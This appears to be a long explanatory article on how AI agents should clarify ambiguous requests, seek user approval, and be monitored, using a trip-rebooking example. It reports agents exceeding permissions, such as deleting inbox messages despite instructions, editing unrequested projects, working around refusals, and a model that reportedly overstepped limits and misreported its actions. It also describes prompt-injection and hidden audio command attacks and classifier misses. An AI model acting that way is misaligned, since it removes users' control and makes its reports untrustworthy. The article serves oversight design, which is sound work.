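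| Time needed to undo a mistake | Expected loss if the agent acts | Better choice | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 seconds | Act | 87.5% |
| 5 minutes | 15 seconds | Either | 95% |
| 200 minutes | 10 minutes | Ask | 99.9% |

So an agent that is 95% sure which restaurant she means can move the dinner without asking, if she could move it back in two minutes. At the same confidence, it should ask before changing the flight. The case for asking is much clearer with "forward", because the word has two readings. If the agent is only 60% sure of the day, asking saves time on average when a mistake would take more than 38 seconds to fix.

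The rule assumes that p is well calibrated, so that when the agent's estimate is 95%, it is right 95% of the time. If it is right only 80% of the time at that estimate, the expected loss on the two-minute mistake is 24 seconds, and it should have asked. The problem is worse when an agent misreads a request without noticing the ambiguity, because its estimate will be close to 100% and it will never ask under this rule.

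The rule also assumes that her answer settles the matter. If there is only an even chance that it does, a question is worth half as much, and the break-even point in the table doubles from 5 minutes to 10. "Tuesday or Thursday?" is much more likely to settle something than "Do you have any preferences for the flight?", which may get the reply "just something sensible".

The harm from a mistake is harder to estimate than the table suggests. The time she needs to undo a booking doesn't include the fare she loses, or the trouble a client has after getting the wrong date. The flight, hotel, dinner and messages all depend on the day, so an agent that looked only at the next step would undervalue a question about Tuesday. If an agent makes 20 independent choices in one task at 95% confidence each, the chance that it gets them all right is only 36%. Answering 20 questions would be tiresome, but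 the agent can ask about the one or two choices that most of the others depend on.

The 15-second figure holds only if she is listening. If her phone is in her bag and she sees the question two hours later, the last direct seat may have gone. The agent can limit the harm from such a delay by asking early and working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, such as looking up the hotel's cancellation terms. It can also make mistakes less harmful by doing less. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An agent that is unsure about "forward" can likewise list flights for both days, or hold a seat if the airline allows free holds.

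### What developers tell their models

OpenAI has long treated misunderstanding as a safety problem. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI instructs the model to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Checking those assumptions is the right way to find questions, but "as appropriate" leaves the model to judge entirely on its own how much of a burden asking would be.

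A year later, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The guidance on asking is now more specific. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reported that when something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In OpenAI's example, an agent that automatically pays bills stops to ask when a payee's bank details have changed.

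The simple formula leaves out a useful option between asking and proceeding silently, which is for the agent to state its assumption. "I'm looking at Thursday flights" takes two seconds to hear and needs no reply if the assumption is right. It protects the consultant only if she hears it before the agent books, so it suits a conversation better than a task she has walked away from.

According to KIberblick, OpenAI also tells the model not to turn a one-time request into a lasting preference, and never to let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If the consultant once took a cheap connecting flight to visit a friend, the agent shouldn't conclude that she likes connections. Memory can spare her from repeating herself, but it can also make the agent overconfident.

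In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the spec's longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of a request. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to satisfy every reading. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. OpenAI gives the example of someone who may regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the concern, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. For the Chicago trip, the agent may point out that Thursday's direct flight costs twice as much, but it may not decide for the user that saving the money is wiser and book the connection without telling her.

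Mowshowitz also criticized many of the new examples for having obvious answers. The changed bank details fit this complaint, since they are a familiar sign of fraud and almost anyone would stop. A bill 20% higher than last month's would be a more useful test, because it might be a mistake or just reflect extra heating in a cold January. How often an agent asks about bills like that will decide whether people keep using it.

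OpenAI's rules on side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes along the way, have become stricter in some ways and looser in another. The model should treat these effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. It also shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step, so an agent told "don't write to the client" shouldn't have another agent send the messages. But OpenAI now lets users override the principle of controlling side effects, which they previously couldn't. Mowshowitz regretted the decision, though he mentioned an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do.

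Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the rules of action in the Model Spec, and thinks the October changes widened the difference. But the two companies give similar advice on asking. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, it suggests that Claude find a way to pose the question and keep working, or make its choices clear and reversible. It wants the most caution just before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. In the formula's terms, this advice reduces q where possible and accepts it where C is highest.

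These documents describe what the companies want from their models, but the models can fall short. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's statement that an agent should ask about the bank details therefore doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Corrections, questions and read-back

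An agent can mishear a spoken request or misunderstand it. Suppose the recognizer gets the important words right 97% of the time and the agent then interprets them correctly 95% of the time. If the two are independent, the probability p that the agent gets the request right is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%. A 15-second question is then worthwhile if a mistake would take more than about 3.2 minutes to undo, compared with five minutes for typed text. Voice agents should therefore ask slightly more often than text agents, at least about names, dates and amounts.

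People also correct themselves as they talk. In "Book Tuesday, no, Thursday, and it has to be direct", the speaker replaces Tuesday with Thursday mid-sentence. Under a general rule in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction replaced an earlier one of the same authority if the two conflicted. If it was unclear whether the user had changed the subject, the model was to assume, when plausible, that the earlier context still mattered.

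It is hard to tell how much of a brief a correction replaces. If the consultant adds "actually, make it Friday morning", the new day replaces Thursday, but she probably still wants a direct flight. It is less certain that she still wants to fly after nine, because that flight might miss the meeting. An application that keeps the brief as a list of separate items can change the day and leave the rest in place. If a new item conflicts with an old one, the application should ask her about it.

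Users can leave a typed question on the screen until they are ready to answer, but a spoken one interrupts them. When a user says "forward a day", a full-duplex model could immediately ask "Tuesday or Thursday?" That might prevent a wasted search, or it might cut the user off just before they say "so, to Thursday". Waiting for a natural pause takes a second or two and will often make the question unnecessary.

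Horvitz studied similar timing problems with LookOut, software that offered help with scheduling. People took longer to be ready for help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. In hands-free mode, it asked aloud and listened for an answer. It waited longer if the user said "hmm" or "uh", and if nobody replied, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Disappearing is polite when the help is optional, but an agent halfway through a trip needs another way to reach the user, such as a notification, and a safe state in which to wait.

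The wording of a spoken question also affects how reliably the agent can interpret the answer. If it asks "Shall I cancel the hotel or keep it?", the user may say "yes", which leaves the choice unclear. "Is Thursday right?" has a clearer answer, but the agent may pick up a "yes" meant for a taxi driver. If it asks "Which day are you flying?", a stray "yes" doesn't answer the question, so the agent can detect the mistake and ask again. Long lists also work poorly in speech. A user can choose between two flights by ear but would want to see seven on a screen.

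Reading the brief back before work starts can catch both kinds of error. The readback has to use different words from the request, because repeating "I'll move your trip forward a day" would leave the ambiguity in place, while "You'll fly on Thursday instead of Wednesday" makes the agent's interpretation clear. Reading back all 107 words would take most of a minute, so the voice model should pick the details that the agent inferred and those that would be hard to fix if wrong. If the readback takes five seconds and the agent is 95% sure it is right, checking is worthwhile for any mistake that would take more than 100 seconds to undo.

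The application should generate the read-back from the written brief that the backend agent will receive. If a voice model summarizes the conversation from its own context, it might correctly tell the user "Thursday" when the application has written "Tuesday" in the brief. She would then approve a plan that the agent doesn't have. With a read-back generated from the brief, she at least hears the version the agent will act on.

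### A full brief or a conversation?

Writers on agents disagree about how much of a request users should specify at the start. Nielsen describes the user as a supervisor, which is a reason to give the agent a full brief. Another reason is that a user who has walked away can't answer questions. A full brief also gives the user something to check the result against.

Some of the measurements support this. In Ghosh's comparison, giving the model the details at once worked better overall than having it ask for them. The voice agents that He and colleagues tested were less likely to do everything the user wanted when the user added a request partway through, though a new request is harder to handle than a detail about an old one. Both results could change as models get better at keeping track of a conversation.

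The case for conversation is that people often discover what they want by seeing what they can have. The traveler in Shneiderman's example doesn't have to decide how much a direct flight is worth before seeing the options. Horvitz advised designers to assume that people will want to refine an agent's result. If they do, a rough first attempt is more useful than asking many questions first.

Long briefs take effort to prepare, and their details may be out of date within days. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their task prompts and standing instructions to avoid "bloated context". If newer models infer more and need less explanation, the best brief may get shorter. But no model can infer a spending limit that the consultant has never mentioned, so limits and prohibitions will probably be the last parts to be cut.

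Much of the disagreement disappears if the conversation happens before the agent does anything costly. The consultant can say at the start that she needs to travel on Thursday. She may not know how much she would pay to avoid a connection, so if the agent asked then, she would be guessing. The agent can search first, at no risk, and then tell her that the direct flight costs $310 more and the one through Detroit costs $90 more. She can choose in a few seconds, and the agent can add her choice and the new limit to the brief before it pays.

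## Permissions and spoken approval

The consultant has chosen the direct flight, and the brief now includes her new spending limit. But the brief is only text, which an agent can misread or ignore. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. A permission enforced by software outside the model is stronger than an instruction. The agent can then ask to pay the airline, but the payment goes through only if the consultant or a rule she has accepted allows it.

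### Six ways to limit an agent

Most products combine several of these limits.

| Limit | What the consultant sees | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Usually nothing during the task | Anything outside the access she granted | Mistakes within that access |
| Plan preview | A list of steps before work starts | A wrong day or an unwanted step | Changes the agent makes later |
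| Approval of every step | A prompt for each search, booking and message | Any step she reads and rejects | Steps she approves without reading |
| Approval of risky steps | A few prompts, such as one before payment | Expensive or permanent mistakes | Harm from steps the system treats as safe |
| Checking by another model | Nothing, unless the checker keeps blocking the agent | Actions that look dangerous or unauthorized | Misunderstandings that look like what she asked for |
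| Drafts and undo | A draft to send, or a button to cancel | Final actions she hasn't reviewed | Effects that nobody can reverse |

Restricting an agent's access works even when nobody is watching it. OpenAI's sample code for giving Codex read-only access turns approval prompts off. The consultant's agent has to spend money, so read-only access won't work for her, but she could give it a virtual payment card with a $310 limit. The card would block a $900 fare but not a $300 ticket for Tuesday.

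These boundaries are hard to draw precisely. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single click can be dangerous if it confirms a deletion, while one typed command may affect files, networks and running programs. A rule that allows clicks but forbids commands would therefore give little protection. Rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", are easier to understand, but the system must then identify which tools delete things. Yan had a language model classify tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

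People seem to engage with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This may be partly because a plan contains more to disagree with. For the Chicago trip, a plan that begins "change the outbound flight to Tuesday" would expose the misreading before the agent spends any money. But the plan might also include "rebook the hotel" without showing that the agent intends to cancel the old room first.

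Drafts and undo let the agent do most of the work before the user decides. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This is level 6 on the scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The action goes ahead if the user says nothing, so a countdown suits a dinner reservation better than an email to a client, and it offers no protection if the user's phone is in a bag.

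### Why people stop reading prompts

Requiring approval for every step can give users less control than it seems to, because they may stop reading the requests. Rearranging the trip may take dozens of actions, and nearly all the prompts will be harmless. After the consultant has approved 30 searches and calendar lookups, she reasonably expects the next request to be harmless too. Reading it takes time and almost never changes her answer. If the thirty-first request cancels her hotel room, she could miss it, because it appears in the same kind of box with the same button.

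Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were clicking by reflex.

Users may well be approving requests carelessly, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. If 97 of every 100 requests are reasonable, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user rejects all 20, along with 50 harmless requests for things she would rather do herself. A careless user rejects 70 requests at random and, on average, stops one or two of the harmful ones. Both approve 93%, so telling them apart requires knowing how many harmful requests each rejected.

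Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The 1,053 paid testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

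Fatigue would produce such a decline, but it can't be the whole explanation, because five in six testers missed the command even near the start. The testers may also have cared less than they would have about their own projects, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for a replacement for prompts. Even so, so few testers caught the command that relying on step-by-step approval as the main protection would be unwise.

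### How practitioners say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
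| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant full administrator access | 56.1% |

Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to let it make changes. Most were also more willing to grant a request if the agent worked in an isolated environment or its access had clear limits. Two thirds were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

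More than half of the respondents would never give an agent access to their email, which the consultant's agent needs to find her booking. The respondents work in software and were mostly thinking of coding tools, so office workers may feel differently. The answers are also self-reported, and people tend to overrate how carefully they read. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers noticed a clearly dangerous prompt, and more should have if nearly half of them had read every prompt carefully.

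The interviews also showed that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user intended, a problem that more careful reading won't solve. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also had permission to edit the other projects, and it changed some of them.

Refusals can be unclear too. Another interviewee rejected several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that interfaces distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the consultant answers "no" when the agent asks to email the client, she may be rejecting only that draft, or she may not want the client to hear about the change at all. An agent that assumes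 she rejected only the draft might ask her colleague to pass on the news.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Someone in a hurry may click "allow" 20 times without wanting the agent to stop asking. Still, experienced users of coding agents turn on auto-approve more often, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

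### Fifty prompts or five

Suppose that rearranging the trip produces 50 prompts, and that approving one of them would cancel the old hotel room before the agent has found a new one. If the consultant reads one prompt in five, chosen at random, she has a 20% chance of reading the harmful one. If the application instead approves 45 actions by itself and she reads the other five, her chance of seeing the harmful request depends entirely on how the application chooses which five to show her.

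| Arrangement | Prompts she reads | Chance she reads the harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, one in five read | 10 | 20% |
| 5 prompts, chosen at random | 5 | 10% |
| 5 prompts, chosen by a method that finds the harmful action half the time | 5 | 50% |
| 5 prompts, chosen by a method that finds it nine times in ten | 5 | 90% |

Five prompts protect her better if the application has more than a 20% chance of including the harmful action among them. A simple rule to ask before paying, canceling or sending would probably include it much more often than that. But if the rule treats hotel changes as safe, she will never see this request on any trip, however attentive she is. With 50 prompts she has some chance of catching it, and a better chance if she checks cancellations more carefully, as most practitioners say they do.

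She also has to recognize the harm when she reads about it:

chance of stopping the action = chance she reads the request × chance she then rejects it

If she would reject half of the harmful requests she reads, the 20% becomes 10% and the 90% becomes 45%.

In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the user's request. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only those a model had flagged. The third set its own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

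| | Approved every action | Model chose what to show | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model picked out all seven unrequested actions for review, so its selection was perfect. People then approved 46% of them.

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, though the difference from model review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Users chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two thirds of the time. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan concludes that "ask" isn't the cautious middle option it appears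 to be. In this simulation, "never" would have blocked every unrequested look at private information without stopping anything necessary, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

People felt equally in control in all three groups, so an interface that makes users feel firmly in control may still protect them poorly. But the study probably overstates how many approvals were mistakes. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome, while only 32% let it buy a $25 lounge pass. People may also have been more relaxed than they would be at home, because no real money or private data was at risk.

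### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a check by another model. Anthropic began making it the default on several plans in August. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, so the change now affects people who don't write code.

In the version that Anthropic described in March, the agent can read files and make edits inside the project folder without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits. Other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval.

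The check has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information at greater length. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

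In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had approved. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and a user who says "move my trip" has not given the agent permission to email the client.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. The user isn't notified unless the agent gets stuck. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

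Anthropic also ran the classifier on the dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers. The classifier blocked 89.0% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, and 110 got past both. Using both would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands to only 89.6%, so an inattentive human reviewer adds almost nothing. An attentive reviewer could add more. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backward for people who carefully check every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

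Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to work in, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

Automatic checking is least useful against the mistake that started the consultant's problems. She said "Move my Chicago trip forward a day" and meant Thursday, but a classifier that compares those words with a change to a Tuesday flight has no obvious reason to block it. Only she can say which day she meant, so the agent still needs to ask a clarifying question or name the day in a prompt.

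### What counts as a spoken "yes"

Nearly all this evidence comes from prompts on a screen. A long series of prompts is even less practical by voice. If asking for approval and hearing the answer takes eight seconds, 50 requests take almost seven minutes. A voice agent therefore has to ask only about the few actions that matter, which makes each answer more important.

OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations to the application that uses GPT-Live. Tools can be connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving tools to agents. When one of these tools needs approval, the backend sends the application a request. The application replies with the request's identifier and an `approve` field, which must be true or false. The application therefore has to convert even a hesitant, conditional answer, such as "yeah, I suppose, if it's refundable", to true or false.

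Speech recognition can reverse an answer by getting one syllable wrong, as when "I can't approve that" becomes "I can approve that". The transcript also arrives in fragments, so an application that acts on "yes" may pay before it receives "if it's refundable".

An application can recognize a spoken "yes" correctly and still apply it to the wrong question. The user might be answering the voice model's question about an aisle seat while the application is waiting for approval to pay. Or the fare may rise from $310 to $390 between the question and the answer. The application needs to attach each approval to one exact proposal and cancel the approval if anything important changes.

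A microphone can pick up the assistant's own voice from a speaker, so Microsoft offers echo cancellation for its voice service. The cancellation works less well if playback starts more than two seconds late. The microphone could then pick up a "yes" in the assistant's own question as if the user had said it.

What the user heard before answering also matters. The application might give GPT-Live the text "The change costs $310. You can't get a refund." GPT-Live may paraphrase it as "That's about three hundred dollars more. Shall I go ahead?" If the consultant says yes, she has agreed to a vaguer price and has not accepted the refund terms. The application can avoid this by playing the exact terms itself, as OpenAI recommends.

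According to LiveKit, an application can mute GPT-Live, a full-duplex model, but can't cancel its speech, which continues until the model stops on its own. The application must therefore keep the model muted during any fixed message, or the two will overlap. OpenAI also advises developers to track the transcript, the audio played and the backend's progress separately. For approvals, these records let the application check that the price finished playing before the user said "yes".

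An application that follows this advice could handle the payment like this:

1. It fixes the details of the proposal (Thursday's flight, $310, no refund) and gives the proposal an identifier and an expiry time.
2. It mutes the voice model and plays a message generated from those details.
3. It asks the consultant to repeat a detail, for example by saying "Pay 310 dollars", because a stray "yes" won't match.
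4. It waits until she has finished speaking. It treats a condition, a question or an unclear answer as a refusal for now.
5. It checks that the fare and the request are still the same, then approves this one payment.

The approval sequence might add 15 seconds, which is reasonable before paying for a flight but would be absurd before every search. It also doesn't protect the user if someone else is speaking.

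### Whose voice it is

In tests with several people, every agent with access to tools made some tool calls that the actual speaker hadn't authorized. Speaker recognition can help. The software compares a voice with an earlier sample and scores how similar they are, and the developer chooses the score at which to accept the match. A strict threshold may reject the consultant when she has a cold or calls from a noisy taxi, while a loose one may accept her sister. Even a perfect match can't show whether she was talking to the agent or to the taxi driver.

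Recordings and synthetic voices weaken the check further, because someone can play back an old recording of the consultant or use software to imitate her voice from a sample. Since July 31, supported GPT-Live audio has carried a hidden watermark, SynthID. OpenAI lets developers check audio files for it, which can reveal speech from OpenAI's own models. A voice clone made with another company's software may not have the watermark, so its absence doesn't prove that a person is speaking. For a large payment, a matching voice is best treated as one sign among several.

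Bystanders can also overhear the assistant. If it asks for approval in a shared taxi by reading out the consultant's hotel, travel dates and a confirmation code, it reveals private information to the other passengers. Using headphones or showing the details on a screen solves much of this problem.

Attackers can also hide commands in sound. In the 2010s, security researchers showed that ultrasound, which people can't hear, could make some microphones register spoken commands. Other researchers altered music or speech so slightly that a listener noticed little, but a speech recognizer transcribed a command. Such attacks often depend on a particular device, a short distance or knowledge of the recognition model, and success in a laboratory doesn't show that a current phone is vulnerable. A simpler attack could use an audible voice in a video playing in the room, saying, "Yes, go ahead and book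 it."

The evidence is better for prompt injection, the written version of this problem, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. In July, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 such scenarios 10 times each for Anthropic. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review in Codex. OpenAI has since updated that review system.

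These results don't apply directly to spoken commands. Auto mode treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants and treats web pages as untrusted. If a microphone picks up a stranger's command, the transcript can attribute it to the user, and a classifier that relies on the user's messages would count it as consent.

### When to move the approval to a screen

An application should usually ask for approval on a screen before it makes a large payment, deletes something permanently, shares private information or sends an important message to other people. It should also do this when it isn't sure who is speaking, or when the details are easy to mishear, such as account numbers and similar names. The consultant can then see the date, the price and the refund terms together. Her fingerprint, face or passcode is also better evidence of who is approving than a "yes" in a noisy car.

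Users can miss risks on a screen too. Anthropic's testers were looking at one when they missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The application should therefore move only a few decisions to the screen, and each prompt should start with what will change instead of a technical command. The application also has to consider where the user is. A driver shouldn't read a payment screen, so the agent may have to ask the airline to hold the seat, or risk losing the fare.

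On-screen approval is a greater burden for people who can't use a screen. Many blind people can use an on-screen prompt through a screen reader if the developer has labeled it properly. Others can't see, reach or operate the device, or can't read the text. If the application accepts only a tap, they may have to give up on the task or hand the phone to someone else. That person can then see the user's private details and approve anything, which defeats the purpose of the extra check.

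Developers can offer other ways to give equally strong approval. A physical button, an adaptive switch or a code entered on a keypad avoids speech recognition. Under OpenAI's guide, applications can send typed values straight to the backend, which preserves the exact characters. A spoken PIN is hands-free, but bystanders can overhear it, so a single-use code is safer. Where speech is the only option, the application can play the exact terms, allow as much time as the person needs and offer a longer cancellation period. These alternatives take more work to build, and some will be slower to use. A lower spending limit for voice approval would be easier to build, but it would give disabled users less freedom to spend their own money.

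### Agents that exceed their permission

Some of these protections hold whatever the agent does. A $310 limit on a payment card blocks a $900 fare even if the agent has misunderstood the task. Others work only if the agent follows the plan it showed, respects the reason for a refusal and describes its actions truthfully. If it asks to "hold a seat" when it is about to buy a nonrefundable ticket, the consultant can read the prompt carefully and still approve a purchase by mistake.

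In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for use in ChatGPT and Codex. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), published by CNA. The model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within authorized limits and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

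These two weaknesses are worse together, because a user who receives a false report may never learn that the agent exceeded its permissions. OpenAI found the problem before release, so its testing worked in this case. The decision doesn't show how often the models already in use exceed their permissions.

Developers can rely less on the agent's honesty by generating each approval prompt from the action itself. If the agent calls a function to buy a ticket, the application can show the consultant the date, price and refund terms from that call and the airline's records. Whatever the agent has written about holding a seat then has no effect on what she approves.

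## Following, redirecting and stopping work in progress

The consultant has approved the Thursday flight and put her phone away. The agent goes on to arrange the hotel and the dinner and write the note to her colleagues. To prevent a mistake at this stage, she has to learn about it and correct or stop the agent before it acts again.

### What she can find out

An application can report on a running task through several channels.

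| Channel | What it tells her | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | Every search, click and message, in order | Which of several hundred lines matter |
| Step list | Which parts are finished, such as the flight | How the agent did them |
| Short written summary | The agent's own account of its work | Anything the agent omitted or got wrong |
| Spoken update | One or two facts, without a screen | Most details, and any way to skim back |
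| Notification | That the task has finished, failed or needs an answer | Everything in between |

The log is the most reliable of these if the application writes it from the agent's actual tool calls. A model writes the summary, so the summary can include changes that never happened. But the log can run to several hundred lines, which is too long to read while travelling.

Spoken updates have to be short. At 150 words a minute, an agent can say 25 words in ten seconds. That is enough for "I've moved the hotel to Thursday and I'm waiting for the restaurant", but not for the new room's price and cancellation terms as well.

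Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, added voice calls on November 6. According to Cursor's *Voice Chat with Agents* (2026), a voice agent talks to the user and hands the programming to the agent in the chat. The programming agent gives short progress notes while it works and a brief answer at the end, so the user usually hears a short update instead of the full written reply. The user can recover some of the missing detail by asking what the agent is doing or what it changed in the code, but only if they know what to ask. On an iPhone, the call can start with "Hey Siri, call Cursor", so a programmer could start a job and follow it to the end without seeing any code.

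OpenAI advises developers to send an update when a step finishes, when a delay matters or when the user has to answer something. A voice model's programming interface can delay these updates. When He and colleagues tested Grok Voice 3.0, they found that the application had to submit the results of all outstanding tool calls before it could ask Grok to continue speaking. If the hotel replied in five seconds and the airline took a minute, the user would wait a minute to hear about the hotel.

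Silence is also hard to interpret. When Lin and colleagues played 100 recorded requests to Gemini Live 3.1 in their Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 tests, it said nothing in response to 22 of them, but still used its tools in 86% of those cases. Google has since released newer voice models, but users of any voice agent still need a way to tell whether a silent agent is working or stuck. An application could warn the user when no step has finished for several minutes and offer to stop the task.

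### Do people watch their agents?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. In the study, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
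| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action before it happens, as new users do, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, as experienced users do. If so, people who turn off the prompts are still paying attention, but the same figures could have other explanations.

The experienced users may be a different mix of people from the new users. Suppose a fifth of new users are professionals who interrupt 9% of turns and the rest are casual users who interrupt 4%, which gives an overall rate of 5%. If all the casual users give up before their 750th session, the rate among those who remain is 9%, even though nobody has changed their habits. These groups are invented, but following the same accounts over time would rule out a similar effect, which comparing users by experience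 can't do.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and it found that people interrupt more often when a task is complex. By default, a new user can reject an action at the approval prompt, but someone using auto-approve has to interrupt to object. Interruptions could therefore rise without anyone watching more closely.

Claude classified 500,000 user interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests they had looked at the work. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without following the steps. In only 5% did the user change the requirements. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice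 between approaches (35%). Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

The study also reports a large increase in how long Claude works without a break, but only in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so users hardly had time to walk away during most turns.

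These figures end in early 2026, before auto mode became a default. Many new users now see few approval prompts from the start and never go through the stage of approving every action. If earlier users learned to supervise by first approving each action, newer ones may not get that practice.

Interviews show more directly what people do while an agent works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four kinds of oversight work, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers.

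| Kind of oversight | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| Prior control | Wrote standing instructions, or listed things the agent must never delete |
| Co-planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces |
| Live monitoring | Glanced at logs or paused the agent |
| Later review | Read the changes and ran tests |

The developers did very little live monitoring. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who checked the logs mostly skimmed them. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This is evidence against the idea that experienced users replace approval with close monitoring, though noticing long runs is consistent with the 17% of interruptions in which Claude was slow or stuck.

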